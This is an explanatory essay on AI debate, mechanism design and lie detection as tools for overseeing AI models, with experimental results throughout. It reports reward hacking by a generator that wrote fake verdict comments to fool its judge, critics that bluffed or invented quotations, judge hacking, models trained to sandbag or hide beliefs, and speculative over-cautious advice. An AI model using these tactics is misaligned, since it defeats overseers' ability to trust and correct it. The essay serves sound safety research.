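The judge can't just believe Bob whenever he insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. In this example, she could run the quick test herself, but most hard questions have no such test. Lying was no harder here than refuting the lie, so the central claim fails for arguments of this kind.

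### Estimating where the flaw is

*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Alice the role of prover and Bob that of estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely a "yes" is to be correct.
2. Alice splits the claim into smaller ones.
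3. Bob gives a probability for each of these.
4. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They split that claim in the same way, and so on, until the judge decides the last one.

During the debate, Alice scores points by showing that Bob's probabilities are inconsistent with each other. At the end, she can also score by showing that they don't match the judge's verdict. Her score depends on the size of Bob's error, and she has to get the direction of the error right.

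Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each has a 90% chance of containing none. These estimates agree with Bob's view that the number isn't prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range Alice picks probably contains none, and Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If Alice splits that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

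An honest Alice can still win. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, he must also give a low probability to something that supports it to keep his estimates consistent. Alice knows that the supporting claims are true, so she can trace the low estimates from one claim to the next until the judge can see that Bob was wrong. The stakes rise with each round, so this late win outweighs any earlier losses.

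This only works if Alice has an argument that doesn't depend too much on any one piece of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* ("rho-stable") if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study would overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 50.

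To keep the false positive rate down, the protocol rejects a true answer when every argument for it is too unstable. Long mathematical proofs are a poor fit because one bad step invalidates the whole proof, but software such as Lean can already check them. Stable arguments should be more common in medicine and law, which often rely on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one, and Bob's winning strategy has to be fitted to the particular Alice. The proof allows Bob an amount of computation that grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each split. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so the theorem is useful only for splits into very few parts. The paper's first version also had an error in its main theorem, which a corrected definition of stability fixed in July 2026.

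### A simpler rule for Bob

Three of the researchers found that error and then designed a simpler debate with Brown-Cohen. In Li, Xun and colleagues' *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks one part at random to examine further.

For instance, Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the claim is true only if a majority do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of finding an error, and checking ten has about a 95% chance. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, one random check might have only a 2% chance of finding an error, but Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

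Here honesty is each AI's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other AI does. However, the chance that a single debate reaches an error falls steeply as the number of levels grows. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels of claims, that chance may be only about 1 in 1,000. This is still far better than checking all 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a tree that splits into 99 at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers, so further progress will require using knowledge of how people judge.

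### Paying an AI to be honest

All these protocols work by changing what an AI gains from a false answer. Economists study the same problem when someone relies on an agent who knows more and may want something else. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies economists' methods to AIs whose aims and abilities are unknown. It assumes that a capable AI can pretend to be less capable, but not the reverse.

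In the simplest model, the right action is a number θ, and the human's payoff from an action *a* is −(*a* − θ)². The AI's payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. Suppose an AI advises on how many days to stop apixaban and always prefers one day too many (*b* = 1). If the right interval is two days, the AI will recommend three. But if its overseer deducts 2*b* from the AI's payoff for every day it recommends, its best choice is two days. The same penalty works whatever the right interval is, so the overseer can correct the advice without knowing the answer.

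She does need to know the AI's bias. Bergemann and colleagues study a weaker AI that can observe this bias, perhaps by reading the stronger AI's written reasoning, and then choose how to reward it. They show that a well-designed menu of rewards can produce the right action even if the weaker AI is biased too. Two AIs can also discipline each other if each one's reward depends on the other's action, provided the possible biases follow a known pattern. These results assume idealised agents that respond exactly to their rewards, and nobody knows how closely a trained model will resemble one.

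### From a theorem to an argument that an AI is safe

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

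1. Training has made the AI good at the debate game.
2. An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The work it does can tolerate some errors.

The theory of debate is mainly relevant to the second claim. The first claim depends on whether training explores enough strategies, since an AI that has never tried the best counterarguments may leave lies unchallenged. The third requires training to continue while the AI is in use. The fourth is reasonable for research that others will repeat, but not for a decision where one false answer could be disastrous.

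Even a debate that always reaches the right verdict may not be enough for the second claim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that an AI can usually win honestly in many ways and choose among them for reasons of its own. Two AIs might agree on the right interval for apixaban while one cites only studies that make a certain manufacturer look good. Each choice may reveal or suggest very little, but the total amount revealed or suggested can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent slant across several rounds, which narrows this freedom but gives the judge more work.

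### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

The protocols also assume that the judge's answers at the last step are sound. The Alignment Forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random errors, which average out if the judge is asked often enough, from systematic ones, such as a misconception that most people share.

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer the argument towards such blind spots. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors is called *judge hacking*. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the simple questions on which a debate could end. If the final question were chosen at random, she would give the wrong verdict 1% of the time. But if a dishonest AI can steer the debate to any of 500 questions, there is a 99% chance that she is wrong about at least one of them. Her average accuracy is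 therefore a poor guide to how she will do against an opponent who knows her weaknesses.

Rhetorical tricks also move human judges towards whichever side uses them, according to Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. AI judges can be fooled as well, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this happens less in training when an opponent can reply.

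Voudouris suggests replacing the single judge with a jury. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 1% of the questions, and their errors are independent. A majority will be wrong on only about 0.03% of questions. The chance of at least one wrong verdict across the 500 questions then falls from 99% with a single judge to about 14%.

A jury can also make matters worse. If 60% of people hold a particular misconception, one randomly chosen judge will be wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85% of the time. As with juries of AI models, the members have to make different mistakes, and people from different professions or countries may still share a misconception. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris and two colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but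 Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), it leaves open whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, whether confident jurors should count for more, and whether people and AIs should sit on the same jury.

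## What have experiments with AI debate found?

Many early experiments on debate used QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about short stories. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions. Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debate between AIs did help, and judges were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AIs judge debates between stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic questions, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

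### What the judge could not see

Julian Michael explains the design of the successful QuALITY experiments in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read. They could support their claims with quotations certified as genuine. The judge chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

Suppose a judge who can't see a story has to decide why a character sold her house. The debater with the true answer can quote the line in which the character gives her reason, and the other debater has no such line to quote, so the judge can get the answer right without any expertise. If the judge had the story, the quotation would only save some searching. To help further, the debaters would have to improve the judge's reasoning.

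When researchers let the judge see the text, debate's advantage shrank. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better.

The results also depend on what debate is compared with. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers use it as a stand-in for RLHF, because nobody argues against the answer. In many of these experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. An ordinary chatbot gives the answer it thinks best, so these experiments may overstate debate's advantage over ordinary chatbots.

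Some questions that come up in advice are like questions about a hidden story, because a debater could settle them by quoting a source. For example, a debater could quote the PAUSE study to show whether its doctors stopped apixaban two days before a high-risk operation. But two debaters could quote the same studies and still disagree about whether a frail patient should postpone surgery.

### People who began with the wrong belief

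Carro and colleagues (October 2026) tested human judges without a hidden text. Instead, the debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, knew more than most people about ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, the 3D printing of organs and mirror-image molecules. The analysis covers 507 people, each in one of five versions of the experiment.

In the basic version, each person went through four steps:

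1. They chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half chose the false one.
2. They chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. In this example, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and then gave up.
3. They read a debate about the specific statements, in which each AI had three turns of up to 100 words.
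4. They chose between the specific statements again.

| Condition | Number | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – | – |

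The strongest evidence for debate is the direction in which people changed their minds. After a debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one, compared with 16 and 18 after a consultancy. Yet average confidence rose more among people who had talked to a consultant, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

The final scores are less impressive. The debate group's 57.6% accuracy, from 92 people, could be the result of lucky guessing, and its lead over the 48.8% for consultancy could also be due to chance. The debate group started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve. Among the 45 people in that group who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading the debate.

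Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helps people answer other questions on the same topic. Another 89 people read a debate on one specific question and then answered a different one. They got 58.4% right, close to the score of the people who answered the question they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% was also not clearly better than guessing, so there may have been no benefit at all.

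### What voting added

Carro and colleagues formed the groups of three afterwards, by combining the votes of people who had read the same debate but never met as a group. A simple majority vote gave the right answer for 45 of the 72 groups. Weighting votes by confidence, so that one person who is 90% sure can outvote two who are 40% sure, raised this to 47.

Most of the improvement came from the debates. In the three conditions that supplied the voters, about 59% of people were right after reading a debate. If three such people make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is very close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues found. Voting also makes the improvement look larger, because it moves scores further from 50%, whether they start above or below it. Slightly fewer than half of the people were right before the debates, so voting lowered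 the groups' scores at that stage.

These results bear on some of the open questions about juries. Discussing the debate for three to ten minutes did not help people, as 63.0% were right before and 62.2% afterwards. There was also no clear gain when people discussed it with two AI models, one arguing for each statement.

### Detective stories

A debater might use rhetorical devices to win, and Liu and colleagues (October 2026) studied what happens when one side does. They asked 369 people to judge debates about four detective stories the judges had not read. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to facts from the story.

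The researchers then had an AI rewrite one side's arguments to use one of four devices:

- *anchoring*, which exploits people's tendency to cling to the first information they receive;
- *length*, which means adding another supporting reason and more words;
- *jargon*, which makes an argument sound more expert without adding to it;
- *fallacies*, such as pretending that there are only two possible explanations.

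Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the device, and sometimes the other side did. When the first speaker used one, 66.9% of people sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average shift towards whichever side used a device was half that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but there were too few people per device to be sure that any one of them worked.

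Liu and colleagues showed every rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point figure therefore covers only devices that had already worked on an AI, and an average piece of jargon or padding would probably have less effect. However, training selects arguments in a similar way, by reinforcing whatever wins, and can involve far more versions than Liu and colleagues tried.

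When one side of a debate used a device, only 30% of readers correctly identified that side. These readers followed it less often than other readers did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit, because the side with the device was right half the time. In debates without a device, 49% of readers still reported noticing a bias.

The paper also reports that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the gap may come from the stories themselves, some of which were much harder than others. Among people who explained their choice, 72% found the culprit in the story of a missing quarterback and only 29% in the story of a missing briefcase.

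### Why both results can hold

Carro and colleagues measured whether a debate moves people from a mistaken belief towards the truth, while Liu and colleagues measured whether style moves people towards one side, regardless of who is right. Both effects can occur in the same debate. The effects of style roughly cancel out if honest and dishonest debaters use stylistic devices equally often and equally well, but if only the dishonest side uses them, the honest side loses some of its advantage.

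As a rough illustration, suppose an 8.6-point shift applied to the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment. If only the debater with the false statement used the devices, accuracy after the debate would fall from 57.6% to about 49%, which is no better than guessing but still above the 41.3% before the debate. If only the honest debater used them, accuracy would rise to about 66%.

The debates also gave judges different kinds of help. An AI arguing about supersonic aircraft could remind some people that Concorde began commercial flights in 1976. In the detective stories, both sides argued about what the same facts meant. Liu and colleagues had also picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had blamed most. Their participants were right only about 51% of the time, even in debates where neither side used a device.

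Confidence predicted accuracy in one study but not in the other. Carro and colleagues found that judgments with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments in the same set. In the detective study, people who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Giving more weight to confident jurors may therefore help when their confidence comes from knowledge, but could do harm when a misleading clue has convinced them.

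### When does debate help an AI judge?

Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges, which developers would mostly use in training. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from the debate, but a persuasive false argument could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

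The researchers also put AI judges on panels and instructed them to start from a true or false belief. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while seven copies of the same model did not improve. The mixed judges also had different personas, so either the variety of models or the variety of personas could explain the gain.

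Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps an AI judge. They showed judges 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, each with a stronger model's answer. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of that model reviewed the answer as a critic and could agree or disagree with it, so neither copy had to argue against its own assessment.

Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested. The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the same three pairs. In the other two, debate made no clear difference.

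For a critic to help, it had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's points instead of just repeating them. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the answer itself in 67 to 82% of the cases reviewed, compared with only 16 to 31% when it had a critic. This resembles automation bias in doctors.

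Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and one of the gains shrank from 14 points to 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same team updated in June 2026, added a mathematics test and again found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability. Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In 94 to 99% of cases, a judge who had read only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as one who had read the whole debate.

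### Training an AI against a critic

The debaters in these experiments didn't learn from winning or losing, although debate was originally proposed as a training method. A 2023 attempt to train models to debate didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report a significant improvement from such training. Both teams used QuALITY and told each debater which answer to defend, so their results don't show whether debate training improves the model's own answers, which a developer would want to know.

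Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 on competition mathematics. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved each problem as the generator, then read the solution and argued that it was wrong as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times per debate whether the final answer was correct. If six of those judgments favored the generator, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The judge did not learn during training and never saw the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

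For comparison, they trained the same kind of model with the judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the true answers. The best accuracy on problems kept out of training was:

| Training method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

With training without a critic as the weak baseline, the critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's own score as the baseline, which here would be the 66.7% that the judge got when it solved the problems itself. On that basis, training with the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap, and adding the critic raised this to 76%.

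Two percentage points may be a small gain for a more complicated and expensive method, but the larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, the generator's accuracy peaked and then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to fool the judge. It began writing comments made to look like the judge's or critic's verdict. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

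With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. For a developer who lacks the true answers, this stability matters more than the two-point difference suggests, because they can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

Training with a critic also taught the generator to ignore a bad instruction. The researchers told it to give wrong answers, and it did so at first, but it later stopped because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is encouraging, but an instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to train away than a harmful aim a model acquired in earlier training.

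### Critics that fool the judge

These results depended on a word limit. The critic could reason privately at any length but could show the judge only a short argument. The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with penalties for exceeding them. Without a limit, the critic learned to write long attacks that exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. It won on almost every problem, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy collapsed.

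A generator can learn to answer correctly only if right answers receive more reward than wrong ones. A judge that accepted 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would be harsh, but the generator would still gain by being right. If the critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, right and wrong answers receive almost the same reward, and training no longer favours right ones.

Even with a limit of 150 words, the critic used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic flaws. The researchers tolerate this to some extent because they discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. But they think critics will fool the judge unless something restrains them. The word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

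Another test suggests that honest criticism is hard to teach. The researchers used the true answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too erratic to learn from.

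Brown-Cohen and Kenton contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who used debate to train a smaller model on easier mathematics problems. In that study, the critic learned to call solutions wrong whether or not they were, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic would first agree with a solution and then attack it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The generator still became more accurate, as it did in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiments, presumably because correct solutions kept some advantage over wrong ones.

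The DeepMind team thinks the easier problems explain part of the difference. The smaller model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Letting the generator reply to the critic may also help. When the DeepMind team weakened its judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Giving the generator a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable and restored most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but their critics had not been trained to win and so had less incentive to bluff.

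It is not yet clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a model write up to 50 answers to each question and selected those a judge rated highest, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. On programming questions, selecting answers by the judge's rating alone lowered accuracy, much as in the invented example of persuasive wrong answers. Adding an untrained critic removed this effect, and also selecting the most effective criticisms made almost no further difference. In early trials, however, the DeepMind team got no benefit from critics that didn't learn alongside the generator. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests, and its generator may not have been optimized enough to find ways around a fixed critic.

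### From mathematics to advice

Competition mathematics suits these experiments because every problem has a known answer, but it also makes the judge's work easier. The DeepMind judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone and could check a critic's complaint about a step by redoing the calculation. The woman on apixaban can't work out the right interval herself, and she would need a blood test to check a critic's claim that her kidneys clear the drug slowly.

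The experiments also scored only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right number. In medicine, someone who applies the same faulty reasoning to the next patient may get the wrong answer.

A critic can truthfully object to almost any medical advice, but not to a correct and complete mathematical solution. Whatever interval an adviser recommends for the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the critic can point to a real risk of clotting or bleeding. Nobody has tested this, but an AI trained against such a critic might learn to give whatever advice is hardest to attack, such as telling everyone to ask a doctor, even when a clear answer would help more.

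Carro and colleagues' experiment is closer to advice, since people judged claims about subjects they didn't know well. But for every question, the researchers wrote one true statement and one false one, and didn't have experts check them. The debaters also hadn't been trained against those judges. None of these experiments combined human judges with debaters that had learned from many earlier debates how to persuade them. Such an experiment would show whether debaters use the devices in the detective stories without being asked to.

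Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on fuzzy tasks by training small models and having a much more capable AI grade the results. This would show whether training moves answers towards the stronger model's opinion, but it would miss any blind spots the models share. For questions about blood thinners, anaesthesiologists could grade a sample instead, but they would be least reliable on frail patients, for whom a debate would be most useful.

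## Can a lie be detected without checking the claim itself?

A debate helps only a judge who can follow the arguments. The woman on apixaban may not be able to, but she might still find out whether the chatbot internally represents its answer as true. If it has learned a lot about blood thinners and is honestly reporting what it learned, she has good reason to follow its advice even without understanding the reasoning behind it.

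People are poor at spotting one another's lies, but researchers can study an AI in ways they cannot study a person. They can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation, and record the calculations behind every reply.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the basic difficulty. An AI controls the vault's machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. Many of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so it predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must have worked out, in some form, that the camera will show a false picture. Eliciting latent knowledge means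 getting an AI to report facts like this, which it represents internally but people can't see.

If people trained the AI to answer questions about the diamond, using cases simple enough for them to know the answers, two very different ways of answering would do equally well in training, as with the model that learned from anaesthesiologists' grades. A *direct translator* reports what the AI represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

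| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator: "Is the diamond safe?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief runs away empty-handed | Safe | Yes | Yes |
| The thief visibly takes the diamond | Gone | No | No |
| The thief takes it after clumsy tampering with the camera | Gone | No | No |
| The thief takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | Safe | No | Yes |

The two differ only in the last case, which can't be used for training because people would mislabel it. Extra cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI could fool.

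*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on training methods that judge a model only by its behaviour and have no preference between models that score equally well. If evaluators make no mistakes during training but would misjudge some situation outside it, such a method may produce a model that says what its evaluators would believe. If the evaluators make mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward will copy them.

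The first result doesn't show how often training would go wrong. The second assumes a model that has learned to collect all the available reward, and real training often doesn't get that far. In the weak-to-strong experiments, for example, GPT-4 did not copy all of its weaker teacher's errors. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than a model's behaviour, such as its internal calculations.

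### Asking the same thing in different ways

The simplest way to look for a lie is to compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, as the MASK benchmark does. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MASK in which a model acts as spokesperson for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination. The model's instructions mention the contamination but tell it to focus on a packaging defect. When a customer asks why the company recalled the drug, the model blames the packaging.

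In most MASK scenarios, the instructions don't state the fact, so Ren and colleagues had to find out what the model believed. They asked the neutral question three times, added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no, and counted the answer as a belief only if all the replies agreed. Without this check, a model that is guessing could appear to be lying. If it picked yes or no at random each time, a single neutral answer would differ from its answer under pressure half the time. All five neutral answers would agree only once in 16 times, and the answer under pressure would differ from them in half of those cases, so the test would wrongly record a lie about 3% of the time.

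Ren and colleagues validated the test in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and the test's automatic verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statements had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with the test's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

The method depends on the neutral answer being honest. If a model gives everyone the same convenient falsehood, the test records the falsehood as its belief. MASK also leaves out deception by omission, and a model playing a spokesperson may represent the exchange as acting rather than lying. Hopkins and colleagues used a similar comparison to build a collection of lies. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with full information, about a quarter changed. Many apparent cases of a model giving in to a user's opinion were probably random variation.

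A user can look for contradictions in the same way. The woman could ask in one conversation how long before her operation to stop apixaban, and in another which day to take her last tablet if the operation is on a Friday. A mismatch shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one or whether either was a lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more often consistent, so contradictions may become rarer even where errors remain.

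### Probes

As a model processes each token, it calculates thousands of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns these into a score. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*.

Researchers choose the probe's weights that best separate honest examples from dishonest ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common kind of training example, in which the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and both instructions are followed by the same words, "The blue whale is the…". Since the words are identical, the probe can't learn to recognise particular false sentences and has to use the effect of the instruction on the activations.

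In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues showed that a probe could find information about truth without any labels. They looked for a score that behaves like a probability of being true, so that the scores of a statement and its opposite add up to one. But a score for what a typical person believes would also pass this test, because someone who accepts a statement usually rejects its opposite. The human simulator is therefore a problem for probes too. Training probes on labelled facts doesn't avoid it, because people can only label facts they know.

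In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on models that researchers had trained to misbehave after a trigger, for example by writing insecure code. A probe built from the difference between answering yes and no to "Are you doing something dangerous?" could predict the misbehaviour. Anthropic left open whether this would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

Probes can also learn to detect something that is only correlated with the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the same model's answer as an ordinary assistant. They measured how often a probe scored a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one, where guessing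 would give 50%.

For Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes scored between 86 and 94% when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. But a probe could score this well by recognising the character's instructions. When both kinds of answer followed the same instructions, one probe's score fell from 90% to 33%, so it usually ranked the false answer as more truthful.

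Another of their tests suggests why. The model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the false answer followed the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 50%, and the exception did badly elsewhere. The probes seem to have learned partly to detect whether the model was following instructions.

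Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the instructions called for a wrong answer. It scored at least 90% in the character tests on all three models. This is an improvement, but the tests used questions with well-known answers, such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun. On one model, an older probe also passed the tests for known confusions almost perfectly but scored 17% in the character tests, so other confusions probably remain.

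Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reported a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73%. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a probe with the corrected rate would flag about 1,070 of every 100,000 answers, and only 73 of them would be lies.

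### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

In most tests of lie detectors, researchers tell a model to lie so that they know which answers are lies. But the instruction also affects the model's activations, and a detector may pick up the instruction rather than the lie. The falsehoods that worry developers most occur without such an instruction. Wen and colleagues, for example, found that a probe able to catch deliberately deceptive models failed to catch misleading answers produced by RLHF training.

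Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared lies told on instruction with trained lies. For the first kind, they asked a model trivia questions it could answer correctly and prompted it to lie. For the second, they created 13 models that hid something. Some deliberately did badly at maths questions in English. Others believed that the user was a woman and denied knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief was real, the researchers gave these models tasks that depended on it, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective has to match the speaker's gender.

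Each detector's score was the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | What it uses | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | Activations while the model answers | 85% | 52% |
| Follow-up probe | Activations when the model is asked whether it lied | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | How the model answers 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions afterwards | 85% | 50% |
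| AI judge | The model's written reasoning and answer | – | 82% |

Part of the drop came from badly placed thresholds, since both probes still ranked a random trained lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. To find other causes, the researchers told ordinary models to keep the secret about the user's gender. The standard probe and the unrelated questions did poorly there too, so this kind of lie was hard for them to detect with or without the training. The follow-up probe still scored 85%, which suggests its decline came from the training.

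Across 31 models of widely varying size, all four methods tended to detect instructed lies better in more capable models. Nobody knows whether this holds for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may help as one tool among several in an investigation, but can't support a confident claim that a model does not hold a particular belief.

Hopkins and colleagues tried to solve the problem with more training data. They gathered lies in 12 settings and trained models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts. The ranking score rose from 60% to 95% on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 70 to 75% on new kinds. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised a model that was underperforming on purpose.

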